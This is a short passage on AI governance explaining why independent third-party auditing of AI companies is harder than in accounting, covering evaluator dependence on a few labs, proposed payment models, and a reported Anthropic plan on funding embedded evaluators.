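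Independence is harder to secure in AI than in accounting because there are so few leading AI companies. A large audit firm can survive losing a client, but an AI evaluator may work with only four or five companies, and even one that takes no payment, like METR, depends on them for continued access. Brundage and colleagues call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have first-hand experience of the problem but would also gain from more auditing. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat's pollution audits, would help less because there are so few evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
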